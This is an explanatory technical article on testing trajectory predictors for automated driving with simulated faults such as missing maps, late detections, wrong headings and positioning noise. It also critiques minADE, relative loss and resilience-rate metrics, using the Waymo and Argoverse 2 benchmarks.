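# Testing trajectory predictors for automated driving with simulated sensor and deployment perturbations

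## What a trajectory predictor receives in a dataset and in a vehicle

A trajectory predictor is software that estimates where the road users around an automated vehicle will be over the next few seconds, a task called trajectory prediction or motion forecasting. It is now usually a neural network trained on recorded traffic. An automated car needs these estimates because it cannot drive safely on present positions alone. To turn left across a junction, for example, it needs to estimate which oncoming cars will reach the gap first. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes such forecasts as the primary input to motion planning, the step in which the car chooses its own path.

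Researchers commonly train and score predictors on public datasets, where the tracks are smooth and the maps complete. On the road, a track can start late, jump sideways or point the wrong way, and the map can be missing. Researchers can test the effect of such faults fairly easily by adding them to recorded data and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Each deliberate change is called a perturbation, and the unaltered recordings are called clean data. Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, using three faults they had encountered while deploying their own models in a vehicle.

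### From the sensors to the planner

When a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van some way ahead of an automated car, five hardware and software components process data about her in sequence, each using only the output of the one before it.

The data starts with the car's sensors. The cars that recorded Argoverse 2 carry two lidars and nine cameras. The lidars measure distance with laser pulses, sweeping the surroundings ten times a second, and produce a cloud of points, while the cameras produce a stream of images. The cyclist appears in neither while the van blocks the line of sight. Once she is in view, poor light, bad weather and limited sensor resolution all add error, which generally grows with distance (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*).

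Next, a detector searches each frame for objects and puts a three-dimensional box around each one it finds, with a position, a size and a heading. It may miss the cyclist for several frames while only her front wheel is visible. It may also detect her but place the box half a metre off or give it the wrong heading.

A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one track per object and estimates how fast each object is moving. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) lists the usual faults of tracks that a vehicle computes while driving: large errors in the estimated state, physically implausible motion between frames, and tracks that split one object into several or merge several into one. If the tracker loses the cyclist and then finds her again under a new identity, her new track has no history, even though the car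 has already detected her for two seconds.

The predictor receives the tracks and, usually, a road map. In the common benchmark set-up it gets no images or lidar points, so it cannot independently check whether a heading is right. It returns several possible futures for the cyclist, which can be wrong even when the input is perfect because she may not have decided where to go. The planner uses these futures to choose the car's path. If all of them keep her along the kerb when she is about to cross, the predictions would not cause the planner to brake.

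Some vehicles also receive tracks through vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), which lets other cars or roadside units report objects that the vehicle's own sensors cannot reach. A sending car usually gives an object's position relative to itself, so any error in its own estimated location carries over to the object. Salehi and colleagues call this V2X noise and distinguish it from sensing noise, which is error in the receiving car's own sensor measurements.

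### The prediction task

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues describe trajectory prediction as a function that requires only the target's current state and a list of future times, and returns one or more positions for each of those times. The target is the road user whose path the model is predicting. Most predictors also take the target's history (its past states), the states of the other road users, and the map.

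In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger and colleagues built at the self-driving company Waymo, an object's state includes its velocity and the centre, heading, length, width and height of its box. The map contains lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps, drawn as lines and polygons with a point every half metre. A separate record contains the state of the traffic lights.

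Researchers can measure how much an input contributes by training a model without it. Ettinger and colleagues did this with an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, given one second of history. Its average error for vehicles over eight seconds was 2.63 m with no map and no modelling of interactions between road users. Adding only the road map reduced the error to 1.54 m, and adding the map, traffic lights and interactions reduced it to 1.34 m. A predictor that relies this heavily on the map will presumably be less accurate when the map is missing, but these results don't measure that effect, because the model without a map was trained without one rather than suddenly losing it.

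A trajectory predictor outputs several candidate trajectories, each with a probability or confidence score, because the past often leaves more than one future possible. For example, a car that slows before a junction may turn or go straight, and the average of those two paths would cross the corner of the pavement. *MotionLM* (2023), which presents a predictor based on language-modelling methods, explains that the Waymo benchmark requires six trajectories per target, each with a likelihood. The models that Salehi and colleagues tested on Argoverse 2 also produce six.

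### Three ways to score a prediction

With six candidates and one true path, a scoring rule has to settle which candidate counts. The usual answer is the best one.

minADE, the minimum average displacement error, is the distance between the true path and a candidate, averaged over all time steps, for whichever candidate makes that average smallest:

minADE = minₖ (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ true position at t − position of candidate k at t ‖

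Here T is the number of time steps, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. Researchers then average the result over all targets. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance between the true end point and the end point of the candidate that ends closest to it. The miss rate is the share of targets for which no candidate ends within a set distance of the true end point, often 2 m.

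Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 5 m/s and the predictor outputs two candidate trajectories. In candidate A the car slows and turns left, and in candidate B it swings out around an obstacle and comes back. Positions are in metres, with the forward coordinate first and the left coordinate second.

| Time | True position | Candidate A | Error of A | Candidate B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
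| 1 s | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 | (5, 2) | 2 |
| 2 s | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 | (10, 4) | 4 |
| 3 s | (15, 0) | (12, 4) | 5 | (15, 1) | 1 |

Candidate A's last point is 3 m too far back and 4 m too far left, so its error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m. A's average error is (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2.0 m and candidate B's is (2 + 4 + 1)/3 ≈ 2.33 m, so minADE is 2.0 m. B's last point is only 1 m from the truth, so minFDE is 1 m, and with a 2 m limit this target is not a miss. The two scores come from different candidates, and neither candidate is a good prediction for a car driving straight on.

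Papers also differ in how they calculate these metrics. Salehi and colleagues first pick the candidate with the closest end point and then compute its average error. In the example, they would pick B and report 2.33 m, where the formula above gives 2.0 m. Waymo's miss rate uses separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error instead of a fixed 2 m limit, and both grow with the target's speed and the time ahead. Percentages from different papers are therefore easier to compare than values in metres, but still need some care.

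A bigger weakness is that minADE ignores the probabilities. Ettinger and colleagues showed that it improves as a model offers more candidates, whether or not the model's probabilities identify the likely one. On clean Argoverse 2 data, Salehi and colleagues measured an error of 0.61 m for the predictor DeMo++ when they scored the best of its six candidates, and 1.50 m when they scored only its most confident one. A planner in a moving car cannot identify the best candidate in advance. Even so, minADE has become the common metric because it allows comparison between models that output probabilities and models that do not.

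### The agent-centred frame

Developers usually convert a track and a map into the target's own coordinates before feeding them to the network. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues describe shifting the whole scene so that the target's last observed position becomes the origin, then rotating it by the target's last heading so that the direction the target faces becomes "forward".

Say the target is at (100, 50) on the map, x pointing east and y north, and faces due north. A point on its lane lies at (100, 60), and a parked car at (97, 55). Subtracting the target's position gives (0, 10) and (−3, 5). Rotating the scene by 90 degrees clockwise, so that north becomes the new x axis, turns these into (10, 0) and (5, 3). The lane point is ten metres straight ahead, and the parked car is five metres ahead and three to the left. For any heading θ, measured anticlockwise from east, and any shifted point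 (dx, dy), the new coordinates are

forward = dx·cos θ + dy·sin θ
left = −dx·sin θ + dy·cos θ

The conversion means the network doesn't have to learn the same manoeuvre again for every place and compass direction. In map coordinates, a left turn in the north of Pittsburgh and the same turn in the south of Miami are unrelated sets of numbers, but in the agent-centred frame they look nearly alike. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues give smaller models and shorter training as the reasons for the practice. However, the coordinates of everything in the scene now depend on the agent's last measured position and heading, so an error in the heading rotates every lane and every neighbour.

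### How the datasets become so clean

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues used the Waymo dataset, and Salehi and colleagues used Argoverse 2. The Waymo dataset contains 574 hours of driving on 1,750 km of road in six American cities, cut into windows of about nine seconds, with one second of history and eight seconds to predict. Argoverse 2 contains 250,000 scenarios of eleven seconds, with five seconds of history and six to predict, from 2,220 km of road, also in six American cities. Both datasets give positions ten times a second.

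Labelling so much traffic by hand would be too expensive, so Waymo used software that runs in a data centre after the drive, which Ettinger and colleagues call offboard perception. Much as in a car, a detector proposes boxes in every lidar frame and a tracker links them. A refinement network then takes each object's whole track, with the lidar points from every frame in it, and redraws all the boxes so that they are consistent with one another.

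A vehicle cannot perform that last step while driving. The offline system can run models that need too much computation for a car, and it can use frames recorded after the moment it is labelling. When the cyclist first appears from behind the van, her box in the dataset reflects clearer views from a second later. The cleaning therefore affects the inputs too, and the history that a model receives in training may contain a little information about the future.

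Ettinger and colleagues checked the quality of these boxes on five recorded segments, which three extra people labelled again by hand. The offline boxes matched the reference labels about as closely as the new human labels did. Boxes from an ordinary detector with a simple tracker, used to represent live perception, were clearly less accurate. Five segments is a small sample, and they warn that the error figures are not directly comparable, because the systems did not find the same share of objects. The detector was also a research model, so its errors are weak evidence about those of Waymo's own cars. Even so, the offline boxes were almost certainly more accurate than the detector's.

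For Argoverse 2, Salehi and colleagues describe a mixture of satellite positioning, onboard sensing, and offline fusion and smoothing. They write that observations were pooled from several vehicles, which would explain objects up to 250 m away, whereas Wilson and colleagues write that the recording car itself observed the tracks. The difference matters when deciding which tracks a single car could really have had.

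Wilson and colleagues made two other choices that remove faults from the data. They interpolated all the tracks to exactly ten positions a second, which removes irregular timing. They also marked one "focal" road user for prediction in each scenario and guaranteed a complete track for it over all eleven seconds. The cyclist who has been visible for a tenth of a second can therefore never be a focal target in Argoverse 2. She may be one of the other road users, whose tracks can start or end partway through a scenario (the average track lasts 5.16 seconds), but the benchmark's main score does not depend on predicting her.

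The Waymo data is somewhat less clean. Some states are missing because of occlusion or sensor range, and a flag marks those time steps as invalid. Training on this data therefore exposes a model to gaps, but seldom to badly wrong headings or missing maps.

Ettinger and colleagues cleaned the data deliberately, so that researchers could study how people drive and walk without also having to deal with perception noise. They say that most earlier datasets contained the live output of a car, errors included. Cleaning is the right decision for that purpose, but it means that a good benchmark score measures how well a predictor works with input from a perception system that no car has.

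### Unsafe without a broken part

When the van hides the cyclist, the car may do something dangerous even though the lidar works and the software has no bug. The ISO 26262 series, which covers classical functional safety, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems and barely addresses such cases. Its companion, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does cover them. Its introduction lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input as a cause of hazards, one particularly relevant to machine learning. Maps and V2X messages are also within its scope.

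The standard's central term is functional insufficiency, which ISO (2022) defines as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or otherwise inadequate description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. Either must contribute to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to catch foreseeable misuse such as an inattentive driver, when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance in the driving scenario that sets off the system's reaction.

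In the standard's motorway example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, even though every component is working as designed. The performance insufficiency is the limited accuracy of perception or classification, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the confusion. For the cyclist, the triggering condition would be her late appearance, and the insufficiency would be the predictor's inability to produce a sensible prediction from a single observation.

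ISO uses "functional insufficiency" only for shortcomings that lead to hazardous behaviour, and otherwise calls them "potential" functional insufficiencies. A bad output from a single component, such as a predictor, is an "output insufficiency", which may or may not affect the vehicle. A perturbation test therefore cannot establish a functional insufficiency, because even when a model's minADE doubles, the planner might still have braked in time. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues use the term more loosely, for shortcomings in their vehicle's representation of its surroundings.

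The 2022 text is still the current edition, although ISO lists it as due for revision. ISO registered a second edition as a project in October 2025 and began studying a working draft in July 2026, so these definitions may change.

### Worse data, new scenes, attacks and different traffic

People use "robustness" for several problems that need different tests. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues distinguish disruptive perturbations from complementing ones. A disruptive perturbation makes the data worse by deleting the map, cutting the history short, or adding random error to a position. It doesn't change how the traffic actually moved, so the recorded future remains the right answer, and a tester can score predictions made from the degraded data against it without further assumptions.

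Complementing perturbations keep the quality of the data the same but change the scene into one that nobody recorded but could have happened, for example by removing parked cars or bending the road. Whether the recorded future is still correct depends on the change. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes work that labels a road user as non-causal if removing it would not have altered the target's path. The recorded future therefore stays correct when a tester removes a non-causal parked car, but probably not when the tester removes the car that the target was braking for.

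Testers choose adversarial perturbations differently, using an algorithm that searches, within set limits, for the change to the history that most harms the prediction. Typically, the altered path must be one a real vehicle could have driven. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues count these crafted histories among the complementing perturbations, while Hagenus and colleagues separate adversarial robustness from "natural" robustness to changes that resemble normal driving. The second classification seems more useful here, because adversarial results indicate how bad predictions can get but give almost no information about how often they will be that bad. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate attacks, leaving them to a separate cybersecurity standard.

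Traffic can shift without any perturbation of the sensors or the map, when people on the road behave differently from those in the training data. Wilson and colleagues mention that Miami has fifteen times as many motorcycles and mopeds as Detroit, so a model trained on data from a Detroit winter has few examples to learn from. Hagenus and colleagues suggest testing for this by slicing real data, for instance by place or type of manoeuvre. The categories overlap on the road, where the detector may also be late to pick up a moped of a kind that is rare in the training data.

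## Designing the test

To test a predictor with disruptive perturbations, the tester lists faults that occur in a real vehicle, turns each one into a change to recorded data, and decides how large to make it. The tester then chooses models, scores them on clean and perturbed data, and examines individual trajectories to explain the average scores. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues followed roughly this order in their 2023 benchmark. They faced most of the difficult choices in such a test, and other researchers have since made some of them differently.

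### From faults to changes in the data

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues encountered three faults when they ran their own prediction models in a vehicle. Road information was sometimes unavailable. Some road users appeared so late that the predictor had only one observation of them. Heading angles contained larger errors than expected, which made the predictions invalid because the models had not been trained on errors that large. The benchmark simulates each fault with one fixed perturbation.

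| Fault in the vehicle | Change to the recorded data | What stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| No road information | Delete the whole map | All tracks |
| Late detection | Keep only the most recent observation | That observation, including its velocity, and the map |
| Wrong heading | Add 90 degrees to the target's last heading | Recorded positions, velocities and map |

The last column matters because a real fault rarely leaves everything else intact. When the cyclist first comes out from behind the van, a tracker that relies on lidar boxes has no earlier position to calculate her speed from. Its estimate of her heading would probably be poor too, since it would come from a single partial view. The perturbed data still contain the velocity that Waymo's software estimated from her whole track, so the simulated late detection is milder than a real one in this respect. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues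 applied the three changes separately, so their results show the loss from each fault but not from combinations of faults. *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents* (2025), which covers tracking and forecasting from several sensors, includes a mixed condition in which each sensor receives a different type of noise.

The tester also has to decide where in the processing to make the change. A heading error has to be added before the conversion to the agent-centred frame, because a vehicle would use the wrong angle in that conversion. Suppose a target faces north and a lane point lies ten metres straight ahead, at (10, 0) in the target's own coordinates. If the heading is wrong by 90 degrees before the conversion, the lane point moves to (0, −10), ten metres to the right. If the tester altered the heading only after the conversion, one number in the input would be wrong, but the lane would still lie straight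 ahead.

Deleting data raises a smaller problem. A neural network usually expects an input of a certain shape, so something must replace the missing values. In *MPA*, a version of the MultiPath++ predictor, Konev (2022) hid parts of the history by setting the values to zero and a validity flag to false. In a predictor that takes the map as an image, a missing map presumably becomes a blank image. A network trained only on complete maps has never received a blank one, so part of the measured drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. A car would suffer both effects if it represented a missing map in the same way, but might not otherwise.

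### One extreme severity or a curve

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested each fault at a single, extreme severity. They argued that earlier tests were too mild to represent the bad weather, poor light and long data losses a vehicle can meet, and that testers seldom justified their choice of noise levels. If a perturbation doesn't resemble anything on the road, the measured drop in performance won't match what happens there, and a remedy tuned to that perturbation may not help in the car.

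An extreme test, such as removing the whole map, is easy to run and describe. It also gives a rough idea of the worst case, though it may miss it. A predictor that works without a map will probably work with half of one, but a map that stops in the middle of a junction could cause errors that a missing map doesn't.

Testing at a single extreme severity cannot show how large an error must be before predictions get much worse. A model that loses a lot of accuracy at 90 degrees might work well up to 60 degrees or already fail at 10. Errors of 5 or 10 degrees are presumably far more common on the road than errors of 90, and even a 10-degree error shifts a lane point 30 m ahead sideways by about 5 m. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues left the effect of severity to future work.

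Salehi and colleagues tested DeMo++ on clean data, then with sensing noise alone, and then with six increasing levels of V2X noise added. For the best of six candidate trajectories, sensing noise alone raised the error by 0.25 m. Raising the standard deviation of the V2X noise from zero to 0.5 m added another 0.47 m, while raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 m added only 0.28 m. Testing only the 2.0 m level would have given the same total increase without showing how much of it occurs by 0.5 m.

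Each extra severity on such a curve needs only one more run over the test data, unless it requires training a new model, which takes much more compute. For a first test, there is little reason to choose between the two approaches, since the extreme case can be the last point on the curve.

### Logged faults and assumed noise

A performance curve still needs to cover a sensible range of perturbation strengths. The usual shortcut is to add Gaussian noise, which consists of random errors in a bell-shaped distribution around zero, with a standard deviation σ that sets their typical size. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) adds this noise to all the continuous motion and geometry inputs of a lane-change predictor, at six levels of σ from 0 to 0.5. At σ = 0.1, the model's F1-score, which combines missed and false detections, was 91% for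 staying in lane but 86% and 83% for the two kinds of lane change. The test shows that predictions of lane changes, which depend on small sideways movements, are more sensitive to noise. But it is hard to say which sensor, in which weather, would produce a σ of 0.1 on every input at once.

Salehi and colleagues tied their levels more closely to physical causes. Their sensing noise grows with distance (σ = 0.001 × distance), so σ is 0.1 m for an object 100 m away. They took the range for V2X noise, up to 2.0 m, from a model of satellite positioning error and added levels up to 5.0 m as a harder test.

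Even so, the test depends heavily on assumptions. An object gets the small sensing noise when the car's own sensors detect it and the larger V2X noise when they don't, so the assumed detection range matters. The earlier paper, *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), assumed certain detection up to 110 m with a clear view, falling to zero at 200 m. In the later paper, the limits are 90 m and 140 m. A car at 130 m therefore has a (200 − 130)/90 = 78% chance of detection in the earlier paper and a (140 − 130)/50 = 20% chance in the later one. Both papers cite other studies to support their assumptions. The largest loss for DeMo++ was nearly the same, at 3.9 times the clean error in the earlier paper and 4.0 times in the later one, so the choice of detection range may matter less than it seems to.

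The pattern of the noise over time is probably more important. Suppose the tester draws a new error for every position, ten times a second, with σ = 2 m. The difference between two successive errors then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 m, so a parked car would seem to jump around at about 28 m/s, or 100 km/h. A satellite receiver's position error usually changes slowly, so a car would appear in the wrong place but move smoothly. Even with the same σ, these errors affect a predictor differently. It can average out the fast jitter and recover the true position. A constant offset remains after averaging, but the predictor's estimate of the speed stays right. For this sort of reason, *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents* uses Gaussian noise, spikes, drift and dropouts, each at several strengths.

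Testers who use real perception output don't have to guess the shape and size of the errors. *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025) pairs noisy tracks from a first-person camera with positions that people have checked. The errors occur in their natural combinations and at the moments when a camera makes them. However, the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of different types of noise, and converting the camera view to metres may add errors. With such data, testers also can't double the heading error without changing the other errors.

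Vehicle logs are better for learning which faults happen, how large they are and how often they occur, while simulation is better for measuring the effect of each one. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues chose faults based on their experience on the road. The weakest part of their design seems to be that they didn't publish the distribution of heading errors in their vehicle or how often any of the three faults occurred, so a reader can't tell whether 90 degrees was a common error, a rare one or one chosen because it is a round number.

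### The test set

The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For each target, a predictor receives up to 11 observations from one second of history, including the current one, and must predict 80 positions over the next eight seconds. To save computing time, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues used only the road users that Waymo marks as prediction targets, which also behave in more varied ways than the rest. Waymo keeps the true future trajectories of its official test set secret because it uses them for competitions, so the researchers held back a third of the validation split for testing.

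Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues had 63,645 targets: 54,903 vehicles (86%), 6,958 pedestrians and 1,784 cyclists (less than 3%). Since minADE is an average over all targets, it mostly measures how well a model predicts vehicles. If the error for cyclists alone doubled from 1.4 m to 2.8 m, the overall score would rise by only about 0.04 m. They did not report results separately for each type. A tester can do so without running anything again, and it would be worth doing for a fault like late detection, where the typical case is a cyclist behind a van.

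### Four models and what they receive

The benchmark compares two simple predictors with two that use the map and the surrounding traffic.

| Model | Input | Output | Clean minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Last position and velocity | One path | 8.83 m |
| LSTM | The target's states over the last second | One path | 5.16 m |
| MotionCNN | An image of the map, the target and other road users | Several paths with probabilities | 1.39 m |
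| MultiPath++ | Numerical states of all road users, plus the map | Several paths with probabilities and uncertainty | 1.34 m |

The constant-velocity model is one line of arithmetic:

position after t seconds = last position + t × last velocity

A constant-velocity model predicts that a car driving at 10 m/s will be 80 m further on after eight seconds. If the car stops at a red light after 30 m, the final error is 50 m, so an average error of 8.83 m is not surprising. The model is too inaccurate to be a car's only predictor, but it is a useful baseline because none of the three perturbations changes its inputs, and its error therefore stays at 8.83 m throughout the test. Any model with a larger error under a perturbation has become less accurate than a constant-velocity prediction. Salehi and colleagues included no such baseline among the five models they tested. They report that the error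 of DeMo++ rose to 2.46 m under strong noise, but readers cannot tell whether a constant-velocity model would have done better.

The LSTM has an encoder that reads the target's history and a decoder that predicts its future positions one at a time, each starting from the last. The encoder and decoder each have three layers of 128 units. Each state in the history includes the target's position, heading, velocity, width, length and type, and a flag for whether the observation is valid. The model receives no map or data on other road users, so its advantage over constant velocity comes from the target's history and attributes and from what it learned about typical motion.

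*MotionCNN* (Konev, Brodt and Sanakoyeu, 2022) predicts trajectories from an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 25 channels, where an ordinary colour photograph has three. Three channels contain the map, eleven show the target's position at each observed moment, and eleven show the other road users. Speed appears only indirectly, as the distance the target moves from one channel to the next. Konev, Brodt and Sanakoyeu adapted an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to output six candidate trajectories with confidence scores. They describe rotating the image so that the target's velocity points along a fixed axis, whereas Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues describe rotating the scene by the target's heading. An error in the heading alone would not rotate an image aligned with the velocity, so whether a fault has any effect can depend on a small preprocessing choice.

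MultiPath++ takes numbers as input rather than an image. For each moment, it receives each road user's position, heading, speed, size and type, and the changes since the previous moment. It ranked first on every Waymo metric when *MultiPath++* (2021) appeared. The 2023 benchmark also cites Konev's version, which outputs six candidate trajectories, each with a probability and a covariance matrix for every point. The matrix describes how far, and in which directions, the true position is likely to lie from the predicted one, but minADE does not use it.

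Konev hid each moment of the history with a probability of 15% during training to stop his model from memorising the training data. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues don't say whether they kept this feature. If they did, their "clean" MultiPath++ had already trained on histories with gaps, which would give it an advantage in the late-detection test.

The clean scores also look high next to the published ones. Konev and colleagues reported 0.74 m for MotionCNN, about half the benchmark's 1.39 m. They used only two positions a second and gave vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists equal weight, which lowers the average error because pedestrians move slowly and are easier to predict in metres. Reweighting their validation results to match the mix of road users in the 2023 test set gives about 0.84 m, so most of the gap remains. In Konev's results for the later Waymo challenge, the total score is the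 plain average of his scores at three, five and eight seconds. If the challenge averages minADE in the same way, the easier short predictions lower the published figure. Differences in training may account for the rest. The benchmark applies one formula to all four models, so their scores can still be compared with each other, but not with those on a leaderboard.

### One path against several

The number of predicted paths may account for part of the drop in minADE from 5.16 m to 1.39 m, which Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues attribute to the map and the surrounding traffic. Constant velocity and the LSTM each predict one path, while MotionCNN and MultiPath++ predict several, and minADE counts only the best one. The best of six paths will nearly always be closer to the true path than a single prediction would be, even if the model has no map.

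In the clean results of Salehi and colleagues, the error of DeMo++ was about 2.5 times as large for its most confident candidate as for the best of six, with the same map and the same network. If the same factor applied to MotionCNN, its most confident path would have an error of around 3.4 m, and slightly more than half of the gap between MotionCNN and the LSTM would come from the number of attempts. This is only a rough guess, because the models and datasets differ.

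To make the comparison fairer, the tester can score every model on its most confident path and report the best-of-six score next to it, or give the LSTM six outputs. To isolate the value of the map, it is better to train the same network with and without one, as Ettinger and colleagues did for the Waymo dataset. The problem also affects the perturbed scores, because a model that spreads its six candidates widely may keep a good minADE under a fault only because one of them still happens to point the right way.

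### Losses in metres and in per cent

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report the loss from each perturbation in two forms:

absolute loss = perturbed minADE − clean minADE
relative loss = absolute loss / clean minADE

The two can rank models in opposite orders, as the wrong-heading test shows.

| Model | Clean | Wrong heading | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 m | 8.83 m | 0 m | 0% |
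| LSTM | 5.16 m | 23.45 m | 18.29 m | 354% |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 m | 18.74 m | 17.35 m | 1,248% |

With the wrong heading, MotionCNN's error grows by slightly fewer metres than the LSTM's, and MotionCNN is still the more accurate of the two. Its percentage loss is more than three times as large, mainly because its clean error is so small. A model can therefore improve its relative loss by being worse on clean data. Constant velocity shows no loss in either column without being a good predictor.

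DeMo++ shows that the same thing can happen with one model and one kind of noise. Under the strongest noise in the main test, the error of its most confident path rose from 1.50 m to 4.79 m, an increase of 3.29 m or a factor of 3.2. The error of the best of six candidates rose from 0.61 m to 2.46 m, a smaller increase of 1.85 m but a larger factor of 4.0. Reporting only the 1.85 m increase could therefore make the model look more robust.

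The miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a high starting value limits the factor by which it can grow. For the most confident path, it rose from 55% to 71%, a factor of 1.3, and Salehi and colleagues attribute this small factor to the poor starting value. With six candidates, it rose from 12% to 33%, a factor of 2.8.

The perturbed error itself is the useful number for a planner, because whether a car can pass a cyclist safely depends on how many metres the prediction is off, not on how good it would have been with a better heading. Percentage changes help when comparing results across datasets or metrics, but they should appear with the clean and perturbed scores so that readers can see what produced them.

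### Corruption error and resilience rate

Testing many faults at several severities soon produces too many numbers to compare by eye. Researchers in online map construction, in which a car draws its own road map from camera and lidar data as it drives, summarize such results with two scores. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MapBench, a benchmark that applies faults such as snow, fog and lost camera frames at three severities. It measures accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

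Their corruption error (CE) compares a model with a fixed reference model under the same fault. Their resilience rate (RR) compares a model with its own clean score. For each type of fault, summing over the three severities:

CE = sum of (1 − model's mAP) / sum of (1 − reference's mAP)
RR = sum of model's mAP / (3 × model's clean mAP)

The mean corruption error (mCE) and mean resilience rate (mRR) are averages over all fault types. Lower is better for mCE and higher is better for mRR. Only mRR uses the model's score on clean data.

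Here is a small example with one type of fault and made-up numbers.

| | Clean | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

For model A, CE is (0.40 + 0.55 + 0.70)/(0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70) = 1.65/1.80 ≈ 92%, and RR is 1.35/2.40 ≈ 56%. For model B, CE is 1.80/1.80 = 100%, and RR is 1.20/1.50 = 80%. Model B keeps a far larger share of its accuracy when the fault occurs, but it still performs worse than model A on average under the fault.

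A system can keep a larger share of its clean accuracy than another and still score lower under faults. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the MapBench faults on SatforHDMap, which combines cameras with satellite images, and on MapTracker, which uses cameras alone. SatforHDMap kept 92.1% of its clean accuracy and MapTracker only 69.1%. But their clean scores were 55.2 and 76.1 out of 100, so under the faults they averaged about 51 and 53. MapTracker also had the lower corruption error, at 61.2% compared with 66.8% for SatforHDMap.

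A mediocre model can thus have a high resilience rate, just as it can have a low relative loss in trajectory prediction. A model with a high clean score can also have a low resilience rate. In the results of Hao and colleagues, the camera-and-lidar version of the HIMap model scores 74.3 on clean data against the reference's 62.5, but it keeps only 41.7% of its score under the faults, while the reference keeps 57.1%. Its corruption error is 110.6%, so it is less accurate than the reference under the faults.

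The corruption error depends on the reference model, and Hao and colleagues use a different version of that model for each combination of sensors. The corruption error of a camera system therefore cannot be compared with that of a lidar system.

Neither score can be applied directly to minADE, because lower values are better and there is no upper limit. A simple substitute for the corruption error is to divide a model's perturbed minADE by that of a reference model under the same perturbation. Constant velocity would be a convenient reference, because its minADE is the same throughout the 2023 tests. With the wrong heading, MotionCNN scores 18.74/8.83 ≈ 2.1 and the LSTM 23.45/8.83 ≈ 2.7. Both models therefore have more than twice the error of constant velocity, which is not obvious from the figures of 1,248% and 354%.

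### Looking at individual trajectories

If the average error rises by 1.5 m, every prediction may have got 1.5 m worse, or one in ten may have got 15 m worse while the others didn't change. The second case is much more worrying for automated driving. To tell such cases apart, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues computed the change in minADE for each target separately and plotted the distribution, marking the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

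Surprisingly, their plots show that predictions improved for a considerable number of targets when the map or the history was missing. They suggest this is because the models have not learned the right relationships between the elements of a scene. That may be so, but some predictions would improve even if a model had learned those relationships perfectly, because any change to the input shifts the candidate paths a little, and some will shift towards the true path by luck. This can easily happen when only the best of several candidates is scored. One check would be to train the same model again from a different random start. If the same targets improve again, luck in training becomes an unlikely explanation.

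Most of the plots cover only changes between −2 m and +2 m, though the paper notes that the tails extend further. The tails contain the largest errors, so it would help to add the 95th and 99th percentiles, or the share of targets whose error grew by more than, say, 5 m.

Plotting individual scenes shows what kind of mistake a model makes. In one example, MultiPath++ predicted paths that left the road when the map was removed. The minADE for that target shows only that the error grew, because it counts a path that is 3 m too short the same as one that is 3 m into a field. If a plot suggests a pattern like this, the tester can measure how often it occurs. Hagenus and colleagues list an off-road rate among the standard measures, along with a collision rate for predicted paths that run into other road users. One scene can't show how common a mistake is, so it is safer to plot examples from several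 parts of the distribution than to pick the most striking one.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

The 2023 tables contain one number per model and condition, with no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. Chance could not plausibly explain the largest effects, such as an increase in error from 1.39 m to 18.74 m. But it might explain small differences, such as the 0.05 m between MotionCNN and MultiPath++ on clean data, or the 0.01 m by which MultiPath++ improved on clean data after retraining with wrong headings.

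The selection of test targets is one source of chance in such a test, since a different third of the validation split would have given slightly different scores. With 63,645 targets, this effect should be small for the overall average, but it is larger for the 1,784 cyclists. The targets are also not fully independent. Konev and colleagues explain that one recorded window can contain up to eight of them, and that neighbouring windows from the same drive overlap by five seconds.

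The bootstrap is a common way to estimate this uncertainty. The tester randomly draws as many driving segments as the test set contains, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average loss. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval. Drawing whole segments instead of single targets keeps overlapping targets together. It is also best to resample each target's loss, meaning its perturbed score minus its clean score, because both scores come from the same scene and much of the variation cancels out.

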